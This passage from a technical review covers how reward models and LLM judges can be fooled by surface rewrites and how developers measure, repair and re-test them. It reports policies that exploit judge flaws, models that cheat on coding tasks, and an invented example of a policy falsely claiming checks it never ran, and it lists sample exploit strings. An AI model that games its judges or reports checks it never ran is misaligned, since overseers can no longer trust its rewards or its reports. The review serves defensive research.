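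Controlled transformations follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or appending "and true is true" several times. Naturalistic ones imitate ordinary noise through paraphrases, typing errors, or translation into Spanish and back. The third type targets particular subjects. For code, one transformation adds the comment "# bad" after every line of both the better and the worse program.

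Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models and counted how often each scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell for all types of model, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. In the original benchmark's mathematics problems, the better response always puts its final answer in a box, and the worse one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping these formats could lower accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognizing the box.

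Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Changes in accuracy probably understate how many pairs a model ranks differently after a transformation, because a pair that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong. Wu and colleagues designed the transformations without searching for the weaknesses of any particular model, and they expect such a search to lower accuracy further.

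### Training a reward model for consistency

To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues added a term to its training loss. Let $s$ be the known score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $\tilde{y}$ be a paraphrase of the response. The model minimizes the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The first term ties the scores to quality, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

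The table compares a standard reward model with the one trained for consistency. Each cell lists the standard model's result first and the consistent model's second. The first two columns of results are accuracy in percent, and the last two are the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Category | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop, paraphrases | Drop, other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
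| Chat | 93.6, 90.5 | 78.3, 82.6 | 5.0, 1.4 | 15.9, 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6, 66.4 | 54.1, 57.7 | 6.6, 6.4 | 17.1, 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6, 78.9 | 75.3, 73.1 | 11.8, 3.9 | 9.1, 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6, 84.9 | 65.9, 69.1 | 4.9, 5.5 | 21.9, 16.6 |

The model was trained only on paraphrases, but the benefit carried over to other transformations. The drop under those shrank in every category, by about half for the two kinds of chat. Oddly, the drop under paraphrases hardly changed for difficult chat and grew slightly for reasoning.

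The drop in accuracy also shrinks when the model does worse on the original pairs, so a smaller drop is not always an improvement. In ordinary chat, the overall drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In the safety category, the consistent model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, but a developer who looked only at consistency would have counted this as a success.

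Wu and colleagues think accuracy on the transformed pairs is a better guide to quality, because models may have overfit the original benchmark. The boxed answers support their view. The consistent model was more accurate on the transformed pairs in three of the four categories, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on safety because its training data contained no examples made for safety.

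They then tested whether consistency leads to better outputs. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B compared the results, and those obtained with the consistent reward model won up to 59% of the time. To check that Llama-3-70B wasn't just choosing longer answers, they repeated the comparison with answers of almost equal length. The consistent model's results won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings, but each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the last figure could easily be due to chance. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases for training, which makes it a less independent judge.

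Selecting the best of 64 answers applies mild optimization pressure, at most 3.2 nats. The experiments therefore don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit the remaining flaws over hundreds of updates.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for sensitivity as well as invariance. In some training pairs, the answers differed in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the model had to prefer the better one. In others, they attached two answers to an unrelated question, and the model had to rate them equally. They object to relying on paraphrases because paraphrasing can accidentally change the content.

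Their reward model avoided the overall loss of accuracy on the original benchmark, RewardBench. With one base model, it scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model. It remained far from invariant, because its accuracy was 19.8% lower on their reconstruction of reWordBench than on the original pairs. The drop for an earlier robust model was 21.5%. When the new model and the standard model each selected an answer from the same number of candidates, GPT-4 preferred the new model's choice in about 67% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. This was true with both four candidates and 32, so the advantage held up as selection grew stronger, at least over this small range.

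In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report that hardening a judge against flaws found by search prevented reinforcement learning runs from collapsing into false positives. None of the ten runs on each of two mathematics datasets collapsed, compared with five and three with the original judge. The result is limited because the experiments covered only mathematics and used mostly small policies.

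### Testing after the repair

Passing the old search may show only that the developer has repaired what that search found. Ray's strict verifiers, for instance, scored zero on the same cases that had exposed the faulty ones, but a policy in training is not limited to those cases. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the answers that a policy had exploited, it exploited another kind within 20 steps of when it had exploited the first.

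Rajan's results show that a repaired benchmark needs another test. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, spent 404 engineering hours and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tested 100 tasks from the new version and still found 23 hackable in a single round of attacks. The maintainers' work didn't necessarily fail, because they may have concentrated on other problems, such as tests that reject right answers.

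After repairing a judge, the developer should run a new search for flips, and whoever runs it should know what the repair changed. Suppose the developer has retrained a judge to reject wrong answers that open with "Great question!". Repeating the old search would mostly confirm that this phrase no longer flips the verdict. A better search would try other compliments, put the compliment at the end, and look for unrelated flaws. It should also use questions that were not used in the repair and have at least the original search budget.

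Each round also needs correct answers, to check that the judge hasn't become too strict. If the search finds new flaws, the developer repairs them and searches again. Rajan cites a project that alternated attacks and repairs and lowered Claude Opus 5's success at cheating on a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### What a useful report contains

An invented report on an accept-or-reject judge might begin like this:

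| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip rate on random rewrites | 3.0% (30 of 1,000 answers, one paraphrase each; 95% interval 2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Repeat noise | 1.0% on the same answers |
| Any-flip rate | 6% of 200 answers after 10 calls each, 24% after 1,000 calls, using verdicts only |
| Validated flips | 30 of 48 |
| Direction of validated flips | 21 upward, 9 downward |

The report needs both the random rate and the any-flip rate because neither determines the other. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives both for models that judge recordings of robots. The researchers paraphrased the robot's instructions, a judge-side rewrite, and removed any paraphrase that at least one of three language models classified as different in meaning. When the paraphrases only replaced words, GPT-5.1 reversed its judgment of success or failure on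 4.1% of them, but 15.3% of the recordings received both judgments under different wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar average flip rates, 19.6% and 18.8%, but 47.5% of recordings received contradictory judgments for one and 59.3% for the other.

The report should describe the search behind the any-flip rate well enough for someone else to repeat it, including which model wrote the rewrites. In the example, validation by people and by fresh calls to the judge lowers the any-flip rate at 1,000 calls from 24% to 15%. The report should also list any wrongly accepted answers among the 18 discarded flips.

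The next step is to sort the wrongly accepted answers into kinds and measure how often the policy produces each kind and how often the judge accepts it. The table continues the example for a run with 256 responses per step.

| Kind of wrong answer | Judge's FPR (%) | Propensity at the start (%) | Wrongly rewarded per step | Propensity at step 100 (%) | Wrongly rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
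| Claims a check that never took place | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Opens with "Great question!" | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stands inside ten pairs of quotation marks | 90 | below 0.075 | below 0.2 | below 0.075 | below 0.2 |

Lyu and colleagues point out that fuzzing alone doesn't measure propensity. A list ranked by FPR would put the quotation marks first. Measuring propensity takes little compute compared with training. The 4,000 responses they sampled for each estimate are about 5% of the responses in one of their runs.

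Rajan's data also show that a search can give very different results from ordinary behavior. He examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and entered a coding model's training data. The model that wrote them had not been told to cheat, and all of them differed from the reference fix. A language model reviewed those that behaved differently on a case from the problem report, and it judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In comparison, the attacks by Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

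Propensities measured before training become outdated as the policy changes, and the original list of flaws may be incomplete. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before reinforcement learning began, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, for problems such as leaked answers and broken tasks. A developer should therefore repeat the measurements regularly. They should also compare the judge's verdicts with correct labels on a fresh sample of accepted answers, because counts of known mistakes won't reveal new kinds. In the example, false claims of a check have tripled by step 100, which is a good reason to pause the run and repair the judge.
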